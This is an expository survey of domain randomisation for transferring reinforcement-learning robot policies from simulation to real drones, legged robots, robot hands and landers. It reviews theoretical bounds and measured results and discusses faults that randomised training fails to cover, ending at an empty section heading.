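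Engineers rarely know in advance which simulator settings are hard, so active randomisation searches for them. A second network is trained to distinguish runs in a randomised simulator from runs in a fixed reference simulator. When the runs from a setting are easy to distinguish, the policy is behaving differently than it does in the reference simulator, and the algorithm chooses such settings more often. In the spacecraft task, the algorithm first concentrated on strong engines, then moved on to weak ones once the policy could handle the strong ones.

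Mehta and colleagues also tested policies outside their training ranges. In one case, a simulated arm had joints so weak that it could sink under its own weight and not be able to lift itself again. Policies trained with active randomisation did better and varied less between training runs than those trained with uniform randomisation.

The method still needs preset ranges and a reference simulator. It may also treat good adaptation as a problem. A drone with a heavy parcel should accelerate more gently than an empty one, so a network that selects settings only for differences in behaviour may keep choosing heavy parcels after the policy has mastered them. The search could also get stuck on impossible settings if the ranges include them.

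### Fitting the ranges to real data

Muratore and colleagues review several methods that, unlike those above, check the simulator against the real machine. SimOpt (Chebotar and colleagues, 2019) runs the current policy on the real robot, compares the recorded movements with simulated ones and shifts the distribution to reduce the difference. It then trains the policy further and repeats the cycle. BayRn looks for the distribution that produces the policy with the highest real-world reward, whether or not the simulated movements match the real ones.

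Both methods have to run unfinished policies on real hardware, which Muratore and colleagues consider the step most likely to fail. BayRn may also converge on unrealistic values that compensate for another error in the simulator. These values could stop working when the task changes.

Offline randomisation avoids the trial runs by fitting the distribution to existing recordings. One method, DROID, needs only a single human demonstration. Another, DROPO, estimates both the most likely parameter values and the remaining uncertainty. The fit depends on the conditions recorded, so if all the recordings come from calm days with new motors, nothing in the data would lead it to include strong wind or worn motors.

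### A bound on the loss in the real world

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, compare the randomised policy $\pi$ with the best possible policy for the real machine:

$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = V^{*}_{\text{real}} - V^{\pi}_{\text{real}}$$

Each $V$ is an expected total reward over $H$ steps. A step earns at most 1 point, so the gap can't exceed $H$.

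Their guarantee requires strong assumptions. One of the simulators must match the real machine exactly, or very closely if the ranges are continuous. The policy must observe the full state and remember the whole episode, and training must find the best such policy for the average over all simulators. The machine must also be able to get from any state to any other in at most $D$ steps on average. A drone that can crash violates this condition, and without it the loss can grow in proportion to $H$.

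Suppose there are $M$ equally likely simulators, one of which matches reality, and some policy loses at most $C$ points on each of them. The randomised policy has the highest average reward, so its average loss is also at most $C$, and its losses on all the simulators add up to at most $MC$. Because no loss can be negative, its loss on any one simulator is also at most $MC$. With 10 simulators and $C = 5$, the randomised policy can lose at most 50 points on the real machine.

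What remains is to find a policy with a small $C$. If the simulators differ clearly, a policy can first perform actions that reveal which one it is in and then act in the best way for that one. This is the strategy of a small test followed by a firm action, and its cost hardly grows with the length of the episode. If some simulators are nearly alike, the bound becomes

$$\text{Gap} = O\left(D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}\right)$$

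If an episode is 100 times as long, the bound is only a little more than 10 times as large, so the bound on average loss per step falls to roughly a tenth. Chen and colleagues also prove that, for any policy, the loss grows with $\sqrt{H}$ on at least one such problem.

The game with two machines and two buttons shows why memory is necessary. The best memoryless policy presses neither button, so over 1,000 steps it falls 1,000 points short of the maximum score. A policy with memory can press one button, see the result and press the correct one from then on. If its first press is wrong, it loses 2 points instead of earning 1, so it falls at most 3 points short, however long the game lasts.

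The bound shows which conditions matter, but it is of little use as a numerical forecast. With 10 simulators, $D = 10$ and 50 steps a second, and assuming the constant hidden in the $O$ is 1, the bound exceeds $H$, the largest possible loss, for any run shorter than about nine hours.

For continuous ranges, the loss also depends on how often training draws values close to the real ones. If the probability of this is $\nu$, the factor $M$ in the short argument becomes $1/\nu$, plus a small term for the remaining mismatch. For a real machine, if values close to its own come up in 1% of episodes, the bound is about $100C$. Widening a range can therefore weaken the guarantee for machines already inside it, because training draws values close to theirs less often.

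### When a fitted distribution finds the real machine

Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, ask whether offline randomisation finds the true values if it has enough recordings. It chooses the distribution $p_\phi$ that makes the $N$ recorded steps most probable:

$$\hat{\phi} = \arg\max_{\phi} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p_\phi}\left[P_\xi(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i)\right]$$

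where $P_\xi(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i)$ is the probability, in the simulator with values $\xi$, that action $a_i$ in state $s_i$ leads to state $s'_i$.

The centre of the fitted distribution provably converges to the real values, and its width shrinks to zero. This again requires that some setting of the simulator matches the real machine, and that the recordings are informative enough to rule out every other explanation.

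Ordinary recordings often fail the second test. In still air, and ignoring air resistance, a 1.1-kilogram drone with motors at 88% strength climbs exactly like a 1.25-kilogram drone with motors at full strength. No number of calm vertical flights can distinguish the two, although a gust would push the lighter one further off course. Fickinger and colleagues show that in such cases the fit approaches the set of explanations that match the data equally well, but they can't say how large that set is.

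Even if the fit succeeds completely and the distribution shrinks to a single point, the policy trains on only one exact copy of the machine as it was during the recordings. If a motor wears out a month later, the machine no longer matches that copy. More data of the same kind would make the fit more precise but wouldn't prepare the policy for this change.

### What follows if the simulators do not include reality

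The short argument about losses limits the loss in reality only because it assumes that reality is one of the $M$ simulators. If it is not, a policy can have a very low average loss across the simulators and still fail completely on the real machine.

Fickinger and colleagues offer a replacement. Let $\Delta$ be the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the probabilities of what happens next in the fitted simulator and on the real machine. The loss on the real machine is then at most the loss in the fitted simulator plus $2H^2\Delta$. (Their theorem has a 4 in place of the 2, but the proof gives 2.) In a 20-second flight with $H = 1{,}000$ steps, the policy can lose at most 1,000 points, so this limits the loss only if $\Delta$ is below 0.0005. A motor fault that visibly changes the drone's response would bring $\Delta$ close to 1 and the added term to about two million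 points.

A policy can succeed without a guarantee. Peng and colleagues stuck a packet of potato chips, which they had not simulated, to the underside of the real puck, and the policy with long-term memory still succeeded in 91% of attempts. The packet reduced the friction, and the lower friction may well have been within the training range. The simulator does not need to represent the cause of a change if some combination of its parameters reproduces the effect.

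A change during an episode is harder to cover. The theory of Chen and colleagues assumes that each simulator's dynamics stay fixed throughout. The family of simulators may include a healthy drone and one with a weak motor, but not one whose motor weakens mid-flight. The test-then-act strategy behind their bound could respond badly to such a fault, because it identifies the machine once and then follows the best policy for that machine until the end. After the fault, it would keep sending commands suited to the healthy motor.

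## What randomisation gained and cost in measured tests

Theory guarantees little unless one of the simulators closely matches the real machine, so engineers have to test how much randomisation helps. A racing drone trained without it passed only a handful of gates, but varying the simulator by 10% let the drone fly lap after lap. Wider ranges mainly slowed it down. A four-legged robot walked without any randomisation, while a robot hand kept improving as its ranges widened.

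### Two racing drones

Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025), in *One Net to Rule Them All*, trained small networks to race two quadcopters, a "3-inch" model and a more powerful "5-inch" one, around a figure of eight with seven gates. The policies had no memory and set the power of the four motors directly. The team estimated each drone's properties from manual flights, then trained policies for each drone while varying every property by up to 0, 10, 20 or 30% in either direction. They trained one more policy on ranges wide enough to include both drones.

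Each policy made three real flights of 12 seconds, the first on a full battery and the last on a nearly empty one. The reward came mostly from progress towards the next gate.

| Drone | Variation in training | Gates, simulated | Gates, real | Reward, real | Average speed, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-inch | None | 46 | 5 to 7 | 8 | 6.5 m/s |
| | 10% | 46 | 38 to 39 | 60 | 7.1 m/s |
| | 20% | 43 | 35 to 36 | 56 | 6.5 m/s |
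| | 30% | 41 | 37 | 54 | 6.4 m/s |
| | Both drones | 42 | 31 | 49 | 6.4 m/s |
| 5-inch | None | 59 to 60 | 8 to 13 | 13 | 7.3 m/s |
| | 10% | 58 | 46 to 47 | 72 | 8.7 m/s |
| | 20% | 58 | 48 to 49 | 71 | 8.1 m/s |
| | 30% | 48 | 41 to 42 | 63 | 7.0 m/s |
| | Both drones | 53 | 46 | 61 | 7.8 m/s |

Without randomisation, both drones flew very well in simulation but failed in reality. The small drone no longer went through the gates, though it flew about as fast as it did under the 20% policy, so the failures were not due to hesitation.

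Among the randomised policies, reward fell as the ranges widened. Gate counts changed less regularly, and the larger drone passed the most gates at 20% randomisation. Each row comes from one trained policy, so small differences between rows may be due to chance in training. The first 10% of randomisation had a much larger effect, which appeared on both drones.

In simulation, Ferede and colleagues also tested each tuned policy 1,000 times on the drone it was not tuned for. The policies crashed in 99.8 to 100% of runs. Even 30% variation did not help, because the ranges still did not reach the other drone's values. For example, the thrust parameter is 14.3 for the small drone and 27.1 for the large one, and varying 14.3 by 30% covers 10.0 to 18.6. The large drone also responds about 2.6 times as strongly to pitch commands, so a policy tuned to the small drone could overcorrect until its swings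 grew out of control. A policy tuned to the large drone would correct too weakly on the small one.

These runs lasted 0.7 to 2.2 seconds on average. A drone that hovered in place would have lasted the full 12 seconds, so hovering can't have been the usual failure.

The policy trained on both ranges crashed in 5.4% of simulated runs with the small drone and 1.2% with the large one. It flew both real drones, about a tenth slower than the policy tuned to each drone with 10% variation. On the large drone it was faster than the tuned policy with 30% variation, so a wider range does not always mean slower flight.

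Ferede and colleagues found no clear improvement when they added up to three past states or actions to this policy's inputs. The added memory might have helped because nothing in the original inputs identified the drone. Adding the drone's true properties did not clearly help either, so a lack of information was probably not the limiting factor. The team suspects that the training was too short or its settings were unsuitable.

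### A quadruped that walked without it

Xie, Da and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, trained policies for the Laikago, a four-legged robot to which another team's policies had failed to transfer directly. The robot learned to trot, moving diagonal legs together, and to pace, moving both legs on one side together. They did not vary the physics during training, and both gaits worked on the real robot. While trotting, it could carry 10 kilograms of extra weight and tolerate a delay of 16 milliseconds, four times its normal delay.

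To find out why the other team had failed, Xie and colleagues copied two of its design choices. They removed the body's speed from the pacing policy's inputs, and they made the joints of the trotting robot four times as stiff. They trained each version with and without randomised mass, inertia, joint stiffness and delay. In simulation, the policies could withstand these disturbances, averaged over three policies each:

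| Policy | Extra load | Delay | Sideways push | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace, original design | 20 kg | 17 ms | 43 N | Walked |
| Pace, no speed input | 18 kg | 12 ms | 22 N | Failed |
| Pace, no speed input, randomised | 9 kg | 38 ms | 13 N | Failed |
| Trot, original design | 9 kg | 17 ms | 50 N | Walked |
| Trot, stiff joints | 18 kg | 17 ms | 18 N | Failed |
| Trot, stiff joints, randomised | 8 kg | 41 ms | 12 N | Failed |

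Randomisation more than doubled the tolerable delay but did not increase the tolerable load, even though training had varied the mass. The pacing robot often fell sideways. Adding sideways pushes to its training did not prevent this, because the policy still had no measurement of its sideways speed, which randomisation can't supply.

Randomisation worked when aimed at one weakness. Randomising only the delay, up to 20 milliseconds, raised the delay that the original design could tolerate from 17 to 32 milliseconds, both in simulation and on the real robot. The Laikago did not need the extra tolerance, but a robot with slower electronics might. Randomising everything cut the trotting robot's top speed from 1.1 to 0.9 metres per second.

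A robot passed these tests if it stayed upright for 10 seconds, whether or not it followed the commanded speed. This is a weakness because a robot that stalled on its feet would have passed.

Later work on legged robots has mostly kept randomisation and combined it with better motor models. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, trace this approach to a 2018 project by Tan and colleagues, in which randomisation alone did not get a quadruped walking. The team had to improve the motor model first, then randomise what remained uncertain. Similarly, *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) reports that training for the Unitree Go1, a small quadruped, varied friction, mass and other quantities by 5 to 20%, but transfer remained difficult until the project added a neural network that imitates the real motors.

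The width of the randomisation ranges still matters. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared three sets of ranges for a humanoid robot. The error in forward speed was lowest with medium ranges, at 0.20 metres per second, compared with 0.35 for narrow ranges and 0.27 for wide ones. Ranges that cover the wrong values can be dangerous. According to *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025), a legged robot trained with too heavy a payload may lift its body too high and tip over, and one trained with too much friction may slip.

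### OpenAI's robot hand

The strongest case for wide randomisation ranges comes from *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019), an OpenAI project that widened its ranges automatically during training. In its simpler task, a five-fingered hand had to turn a block to one requested orientation after another. A trial ended when the hand reached 50 successes, dropped the block or ran out of time.

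The fairest comparison is between two policies that each trained for two weeks. The policy with manually set ranges averaged 42.5 successes in simulation and 2.7 on the real hand. The policy with automatically widened ranges averaged 40.5 in simulation and 13.3 on the real hand. The simulated scores did not predict this difference. A policy with still wider ranges averaged 32.0 on the real hand, but it had trained for much longer and with more computing power.

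A policy from OpenAI's earlier project, trained with manually set randomisation ranges, had averaged 18.8 successes on an earlier version of the set-up, but it averaged 4.0 when the team ran it again after modifying the hand.

The Rubik's cube was harder. In every trial, the hand had to carry out the same randomly drawn scramble of 43 steps, counting face turns and flips of the whole cube. The best policy averaged 26.8 steps and completed the sequence in two of ten trials, using a cube that measured the angles of its faces. With cameras alone, it averaged 12.8 steps and never finished. The policy with hand-set randomisation ranges averaged 1.8 steps.

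Akkaya and colleagues then disturbed the hand in ways it had not met in training. They put a rubber glove on it, tied fingers together, covered it with a blanket and prodded the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The hand still flipped the cube and turned its faces in every case, but the team did not measure how much its performance dropped. As with the packet of potato chips under the puck, variation in the simulated friction may already have covered part of the glove's effect.

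The puck experiment of Peng and colleagues had left open whether policies with long-term memory adjust to the machine, but there is good evidence that the hand's policy used its memory to adapt. In simulation, the first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around 4 seconds. When the team erased the memory partway through, the next flip was slow again. Another network, given only the contents of the memory, predicted whether the block was larger or smaller than average. It was right 68% of the time for a policy trained with narrow randomisation ranges and 83% for one trained with wide ranges, compared with 50% for guessing.

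The same simulations also included runs in which a random joint stopped moving after the tenth flip. The failure rate jumped, then gradually fell as the policy adjusted, but the hand never did quite as well as one whose joint had been broken from the start. The team suggests that the policy's memory may have settled on a description of the undamaged hand.

### Correcting the simulator

Engineers can also make the simulator more accurate. Akkaya and colleagues, whose project is famous for randomisation, trained policies for a simplified Rubik's cube in their old simulator and in one adjusted to match recorded finger movements. The average number of face turns on the real hand rose from 4.8 with the old simulator to 14.3 with the adjusted one, over ten trials each.

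In *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning*, Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues (2025) studied both approaches with a model car on a 17-metre track. They fitted the simulator, including its steering and motor delays, to 36 minutes of recorded driving. They then varied either the tyre friction alone or all of the car's properties.

More variation in friction made the laps slower but kept the car closer to the track. Varying everything led to slower laps and larger departures from the track than varying friction alone. The policy had no memory, so it had to drive in a way that suited every simulated car.

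Leaving the steering and motor delay out of the simulator slowed the policy far more than slightly wrong randomisation ranges would. The average lap time rose from 5.77 to 6.79 seconds because the policy steered too late. With the delay modelled and friction varied by only about 2%, the policy's fastest lap beat an expert human driver's by 0.29 seconds. Czechmanowski and colleagues conclude that randomisation can't fully make up for an inaccurate simulator, although a little randomisation still helps when the simulator is accurate.

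The drone results support the second half of that conclusion, because Ferede and colleagues had also measured their drones and their policies still failed without randomisation. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* accordingly recommends measuring the important properties first and randomising the remaining uncertainty.

Some newer methods learn a correction from real runs instead of fitting physical properties. He and Xu describe a method by He, Gao and colleagues (2025) that learns to adjust a humanoid robot's simulated actions so that the results match the real ones, then continues training in the corrected simulator. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) adapts a walking policy inside a learned model of the robot's movements. It reports that, with a 15-kilogram payload, a rival method trained on wide ranges produced a gait that was too conservative,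 even though that method estimates the robot's properties as the robot moves.

Learned models introduce their own errors. In one comparison from the same project, a learned model predicted stable walking for a policy that failed catastrophically in the reference simulator. When a project combines several remedies, it's unclear how much each contributes. He and Xu note that measuring this would take matched experiments, in which only one component changes at a time.

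### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the robots. Xie and colleagues' robot had little delay, a body mass known to within about 5%, and soft joints that made model errors less important, so there was little left for randomisation to fix. A racing drone has less margin for error, because at 7 metres per second a small error in thrust can carry it outside a gate within a fraction of a second.

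The choice of which parameters to randomise also matters, and simulated tests can be a poor guide to it. *Learning to Drift with Individual Wheel Drive* (2025) trained a small car to slide through figures of eight. In simulation, the policy trained with every kind of randomisation succeeded in 75% of trials, while the one trained without random disturbances to the car's motion succeeded in 80%. Only the policy trained with every kind worked on the real car. For robot arms that work from camera images, *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) found that varying the camera position and table height helped more than varying lighting, backgrounds or clutter.

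It may not even be necessary to vary physical properties. Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020), in *Crossing the Gap*, ran 469 trials on a real arm and compared full randomisation of up to 67 parameters with random forces applied to an otherwise fixed simulator. These are the success rates of their memoryless policies in 21 real trials per task:

| Task | No randomisation | Full randomisation | Random forces |
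|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 19% | 62% | 86% |
| Push a block | 19% | 33% | 81% |

The advantage of random forces could be due to chance in the reaching task, but this is unlikely in the pushing task. The advantage may result as much from tuning as from physics, because the full set of ranges took days to adjust, the forces took only hours, and the team deliberately limited the tuning for each task.

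Their policies with memory usually did worse, succeeding at reaching only 14% of the time under full randomisation. Valassakis and colleagues suggest that episodes of six to eight seconds were too short for the policy to identify the machine. But Peng and colleagues' puck policy did well with memory in episodes of only about four seconds. The amount of training is another possible reason, since OpenAI trained its hand policy for weeks or months on thousands of processors.

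Finally, some tests favour randomisation by design. In *GzDRL* (2026), where a simulated quadrotor balanced a pendulum, the randomised policy earned an average reward of 643 on varied dynamics, compared with 440 for a policy trained on fixed dynamics. The report describes only one variation range, 10% either way, so the randomised policy was apparently tested on the range it was trained on. Such a test measures robustness to familiar variation. It doesn't measure performance beyond the training range, where the drone policies of Ferede and colleagues failed almost every time.

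### Slower motion, hesitation or outright failure

The best-documented drawback of wide randomisation ranges is lower speed. The real drones flew 10 and 19% slower with 30% variation than with 10%, and the quadruped's top speed fell by 18%. These losses are about as large as the 8 to 25% reduction in corrections that the formula for cautious control gives when motor strength is uncertain. The match may be a coincidence, because a drone's speed is not proportional to the size of its corrections.

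Randomisation ranges that are too wide for a task can also stop a policy from learning it. In *Analysis of Randomization Effects on Sim2Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Josifovski, Malmir and colleagues trained a policy to move a real robot arm to a point and hold it there. At first, the fully randomised policy performed best among the learned policies. When they lowered the arm's top speed in training but kept the same ranges, the randomised policy did much worse than one trained without randomisation, both in simulation and on the real arm.

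But too little randomisation can cause oscillation. In the first of those experiments, the fully randomised policy settled near most targets, while the others jittered visibly around them. The effect was worse in *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026). The policy trained without randomisation survived about as well as the others in simulation, but on the real bicycle it caused strong vibrations and immediate falls.

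OpenAI's hand may have dithered less with wider randomisation ranges. In the two-week comparison, the real hand took 32 seconds per success with manually set ranges and 4 seconds with automatically widened ones. With the manual ranges, it must have held the block for long periods without completing a turn, though it is unclear from the figures whether it was idle or trying repeatedly. Even the best cube policy sometimes got stuck on a turn. It usually changed its grip and eventually succeeded, but the team had the impression that it was more likely to drop the cube after a long struggle. They suspect that after several seconds with the cube nearly motionless, the policy's memory no longer held the information needed for a flip.

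The result closest to a measurement of hesitation comes from a third task from Valassakis and colleagues, in which the arm had to tilt a cardboard plate to slide an object to a marked spot. Without randomisation, the object fell off in all seven real trials. With random forces, it reached the spot once and fell off four times. With a memoryless policy trained under full randomisation, the object neither fell off nor reached the spot in any real trial, although the policy had succeeded in 40% of simulated trials. The plate may have tilted too little to overcome friction, or the object may have slid and stopped in the wrong place. The published success and fall rates do not distinguish between the two.

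## Real faults and events that randomisation does not cover

An anomaly is a real fault or event that the designers did not represent in training. It can fall outside the randomised simulations for several reasons, and a range that was too narrow is only the easiest one to fix. For the small delivery drone, whose simulated mass ran from 0.9 to 1.3 kilograms, the gaps might look like this (the examples are made up):

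| What training lacked | Example | Would a wider range help? |
|---|---|---|
| The value | The drone and its parcel weigh 1.6 kg | Yes |
| The parameter | The parcel hangs off-centre, and training never varied the balance point | No, the balance point needs a range of its own |
| The physics | The parcel swings on a strap, and the simulator has only rigid parts | No |
| The timing | A motor weakens halfway through a flight | No, if every simulated flight keeps one motor strength |
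| A false reading | Ice blocks the speed sensor, which keeps repeating its last value | Only if the simulator can produce this error |
| The event | Police close the street where the drone should land | No, there is no range to widen |

The theoretical guarantees assume that one of the simulators matches the real machine, and most of these gaps violate that assumption. Some policies cope anyway, and others may fail even when the assumption nominally holds.

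### Values outside the range

Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MAVEN*, trained simulated drones to fly through a series of waypoints after one rotor had lost part of its maximum thrust. The randomised policy trained on losses of 0 to 50%. An adaptive policy trained on the same span of losses, with a second network that reads recent flight data and condenses the drone's behaviour into six numbers for the policy to use. The team then tested each policy on 100 random courses, including some with a 60% loss:

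| Policy | 30% loss | 45% loss | 60% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on a healthy drone | 69% | 11% | 0% |
| Randomised | above 96% | above 96% | 31% |
| Adaptive | near 100% | near 100% | over 70% |

The drone can still fly when one rotor loses 60% of its thrust. Its full thrust is 3.5 times its weight, so a healthy rotor can lift 0.875 of the weight, and hovering takes 0.25 from each rotor. The damaged rotor can still lift 0.35. That leaves little margin for steering, but the adaptive policy completed most of the courses. Zhou and colleagues report fast manoeuvres on a real drone at a 70% loss, where the weak rotor can lift 0.26 of the weight, barely enough to hover.

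Leaving the training range did less harm when the team changed the drone's mass. The randomised policy was trained on masses from 250 to 500 grams, but at 550 grams it still finished a test course in 3.07 seconds, compared with 2.12 for a specialist policy trained on exactly that mass and 2.13 for the adaptive one. It was also slow inside its range, taking 2.63 seconds at 260 grams against 1.54 for the specialist at that mass. Slightly exceeding a training range can therefore be harmless, whereas the racing drones of Ferede and colleagues nearly always crashed when their properties were far outside theirs.

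### Combinations that training never draws

A range can include a fault that never comes up in training. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real*, list ten randomised parameters for a small four-legged robot called Minitaur, including mass, motor strength, delay and battery voltage. They drew each value evenly from its range at the start of an episode. If the draws are independent, the chance that all ten fall in the top tenth of their ranges is

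$$0.1^{10} = \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000{,}000}$$

or one episode in ten billion. Training lasted 7 million steps, with up to 1,000 steps in an episode. Even if every episode had ended after one step, the chance of meeting this combination once would have been 0.07%.

Less extreme combinations are rare too. In 7,000 full-length episodes, two particular parameters would both fall in their top tenth about 70 times, three would do so about seven times, and four less than once on average.

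Extreme values often have a common cause, so they coincide more often than they would if sampled independently. A low battery, for example, weakens all of a drone's motors together. Engineers who know the cause can simulate it directly, for instance by sampling the battery's charge and calculating the motor strengths from it.

A policy may also handle a combination of conditions it was not trained on, because training with extra mass partly prepares it for weak motors. The calculation identifies what training leaves out, but a test is needed to find out whether the policy fails there.

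Widening the ranges makes this problem worse. If all ten ranges double in width, only one episode in 1,024 has every value inside the old ranges. In Tan and colleagues' training, that would be about seven full-length episodes.

### Quantities that nobody varied

Widening the ranges of the randomised parameters does not help with a parameter that is not randomised. Tan and colleagues tested simulated robots whose inertia, or resistance to turning, was 50 to 150% of normal. A controller trained without randomisation could do much worse when the inertia differed from its training value. One trained with randomisation performed about equally well across the whole range, but its best performance was lower than the other controller's best.

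Some quantities can be left unvaried in training without harm, but engineers can't tell which ones from a list of parameters. In *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, a policy for the four-legged Go1 was trained at 50 decisions a second, and its movement looked more agile and stable when the real robot ran it at 100. But for the arm that pushed a puck, fixing the time between actions in training sharply reduced success.

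The Go1 also stumbled under three increasingly hard kicks but never fell over completely. This is weaker evidence of robustness to new events than it seems, because its training had included a sudden push every 10 to 15 seconds.

### Physics missing from the simulator

The original paper on Minitaur supports He and Xu's reading that randomisation alone was not enough, with one reservation about what the team compared.

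The simulator's standard motor model set each motor's effort so that the joint met its target condition at the end of the time step. A real controller has only the present measurement, so settings that were stable in simulation could make the real motors oscillate. Tan and colleagues replaced this with an ideal electric motor model, in which torque is proportional to current. Controllers that worked in this simulation often left the real robot sinking to the ground or unable to lift its feet. Real torque levels off at high currents, which the new model left out. The simulator also had no delay, whereas the real policy worked with measurements 15 to 19 milliseconds old. Policies trained without simulated delay often began to oscillate on hardware and then failed.

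One study compared three ways of training a trotting gait: in the basic simulator, in the basic simulator with random pushes, and in a corrected simulator with random pushes. The researchers trained 100 controllers each way and ran the three with the best simulated scores three times each on the real robot. All the chosen controllers did well in simulation, but only those from the corrected simulator did comparably well in reality. Both corrections, the motor model and the delay, were necessary.

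This comparison used random pushes rather than randomised parameters, but Tan and colleagues found that the two had similar effects and reported them under one name. The conclusion therefore probably applies to both. Randomisation did help once the simulator was accurate. With randomisation and fewer sensor inputs, the robot trotted more than three metres in all nine runs without losing its balance.

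Varying the motor strength can't replace a better motor model. For example, suppose a motor's torque equals its current up to 10 units and then stays at 10. At a current of 5 it delivers all of the ideal torque, and at 20 it delivers half. A randomised strength factor applies to every command in an episode, so it can't be both 1, which is right for currents up to 10, and 0.5, which is right for a current of 20. Extending the range down to 0.5 only adds motors that are weak at every current.

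*Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) reports a clearer test on a larger robot, ANYmal, which has four legs and springs in its joints. The team trained walking policies with three different motor models and kept everything else the same, including 30 randomised versions of the robot's body with masses varied by up to 15%. One model assumed perfect motors, another was a detailed hand-built model that the team tuned for more than a week, and the third was a small neural network trained on less than four minutes of recorded leg movements.

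With either of the first two models, the real robot fell before completing a step, and its limbs shook violently. The team suspects these models did not properly account for the various delays. With the learned motor model, the robot walked for five minutes without failing. On movements like those of the trained policy, the learned model's torque predictions were off by an average of 0.97 newton metres, compared with 5.74 for the perfect-motor model.

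The same project provides some of the best evidence that policies can tolerate changes they never trained on. Over more than three months, the robot gained about 2 kilograms of equipment and a new drive with a spring three times as stiff. Hwangbo and colleagues report that all their policies kept working robustly, though they give no measurements. The randomised masses may have covered the extra weight, but nothing in the training represented the stiffer spring. The policies may have tolerated the spring because it changed only part of the robot, whereas the old motor models were wrong in every joint at every step.

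Touch may be harder to simulate than motors. Contact forces change quickly and depend on tiny surface details that robot description files don't record. He and Xu therefore expect randomisation to work less reliably for touch than for vision, but no controlled study has compared the two.

### Faults that begin partway through a task

Most training keeps the simulated robot unchanged for a whole episode, so a robot may have walked thousands of times with a weak leg but never had a leg weaken while it was moving at full speed.

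Memory does not automatically solve this, because it includes observations from before the fault. Suppose a policy estimates motor strength by averaging over the whole run, and a motor drops to half strength after 500 steps. Fifty steps later, the estimate is still about 95%. An average over the last ten steps would reach 50% ten steps after the drop, but it would react more to noise. A similar lag may partly explain why OpenAI's robot hand never fully adjusted to a joint that failed midway.

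*Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) describes a network that estimates the remaining strength of each joint from the last ten steps of actions and observations and passes the estimates to the policy. In one simulated run, five of the twelve joints of a four-legged Go2 robot lost strength after 1.5 seconds. A standard policy lost its balance, while the policy with the estimates kept walking. This is a single example, and the team leaves faults that change over time to future work.

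A real drone has also coped with a change in mass in mid-air. Zhou and colleagues attached magnets to the drone while it hovered after finishing a course, then had it fly the course again. One policy made three such flights without landing, although each simulated drone in its training had kept a constant mass. However, the mass changed during a steady hover, and a drone would have much less time to adapt if a parcel shifted in a tight turn.

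Simulated training can include changes within an episode. In *Integrated Guidance and Control for Lunar Landing using a Stabilized Seeker*, Gaudet and Furfaro (2021) move the landing site four times during each descent, the last time when the craft is 100 metres away. The craft's centre of mass also shifts by up to 10 centimetres as it burns fuel. Engine failures, however, are either present from the start of the descent or do not occur. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) examines how much recent history a legged robot's policy needs to infer a sudden loss of motor power.

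Randomising the moment of failure multiplies the number of cases. With twelve joints, four levels of weakness and 100 possible starting moments, there are 4,800 possible single-joint faults. If two joints fail at the same moment, there are 105,600. A policy does not need separate training on each one, but a test of a few faults covers only a small share of them.

### Engine failures and false readings

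Engineers can include faults in training. Gaudet, Linares and Furfaro did this for a simulated Mars lander in *Adaptive Guidance and Integrated Navigation with Reinforcement Meta-Learning* (2019). In half the landings, an engine failure cut the thrust in one horizontal direction to 40% and the vertical thrust to two-thirds.

They ran a separate test with false sensor readings, in which the measured position and velocity could each be wrong by up to 10% for the whole descent. The policies trained with these errors too. Some had a memory, which the team trained over stretches of 1, 20 or 60 steps (0.2, 4 or 12 seconds). The worst results in 10,000 landings per policy were:

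| Guidance | Engine failure: worst touchdown speed | False readings: worst distance from target |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional formula | 63.1 m/s | 75.7 m |
| Memoryless policy | 4.8 m/s | 3.3 m |
| Memory, 1 step | 42.9 m/s | 59.6 m |
| Memory, 20 steps | 1.15 m/s | 183.8 m |
| Memory, 60 steps | 1.16 m/s | 5.5 m |

The training reward treated a touchdown below 2 metres per second and within 5 metres of the target as good. With an engine failure, only the two policies with longer memory always landed below that speed. This is strong evidence that a policy can handle a serious fault it has trained on, at least in simulation and when the fault is present from the start.

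The false readings reversed the ranking. The policy with a 20-step memory did best with a failed engine but had the largest single miss with false readings, although its average miss was only 0.6 metres. Gaudet and colleagues suggest that it responded to the sensor error as if it were a force. If a burn changes the lander's speed by 10 metres per second and the sensor shows 11, the extra 1 could come from the sensor or from a gust. If the policy compensates for a gust that isn't there, it steers the lander off course. The memoryless policy can't make this mistake because it doesn't compare successive readings.

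Training on a sensor error also can't restore information that the sensor no longer provides. In another test, the lander received only readings from four simulated radar altimeters. Their average error grew as the lander neared the ground, from 4 metres at the 800-metre level of the terrain map to 122 metres at the 500-metre level. Even with a 200-step memory, the lander arrived at an average of 23 metres per second.

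A frozen sensor could cause a stall. If a camera kept sending the same picture, the policy would receive much the same input as the copied images that often made Chuang and colleagues' simulated car stop for no reason.

The hardware also has to leave the policy a way to compensate for a fault. Training on engine failures would not help a lander with a single main engine. The asteroid lander in *Seeker Based Adaptive Guidance via Reinforcement Meta-Learning* (Gaudet, Linares and Furfaro, 2019) has twelve thrusters, arranged so that it can still move and turn in every direction if any one fails.

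### Tests with weak and unfamiliar joints

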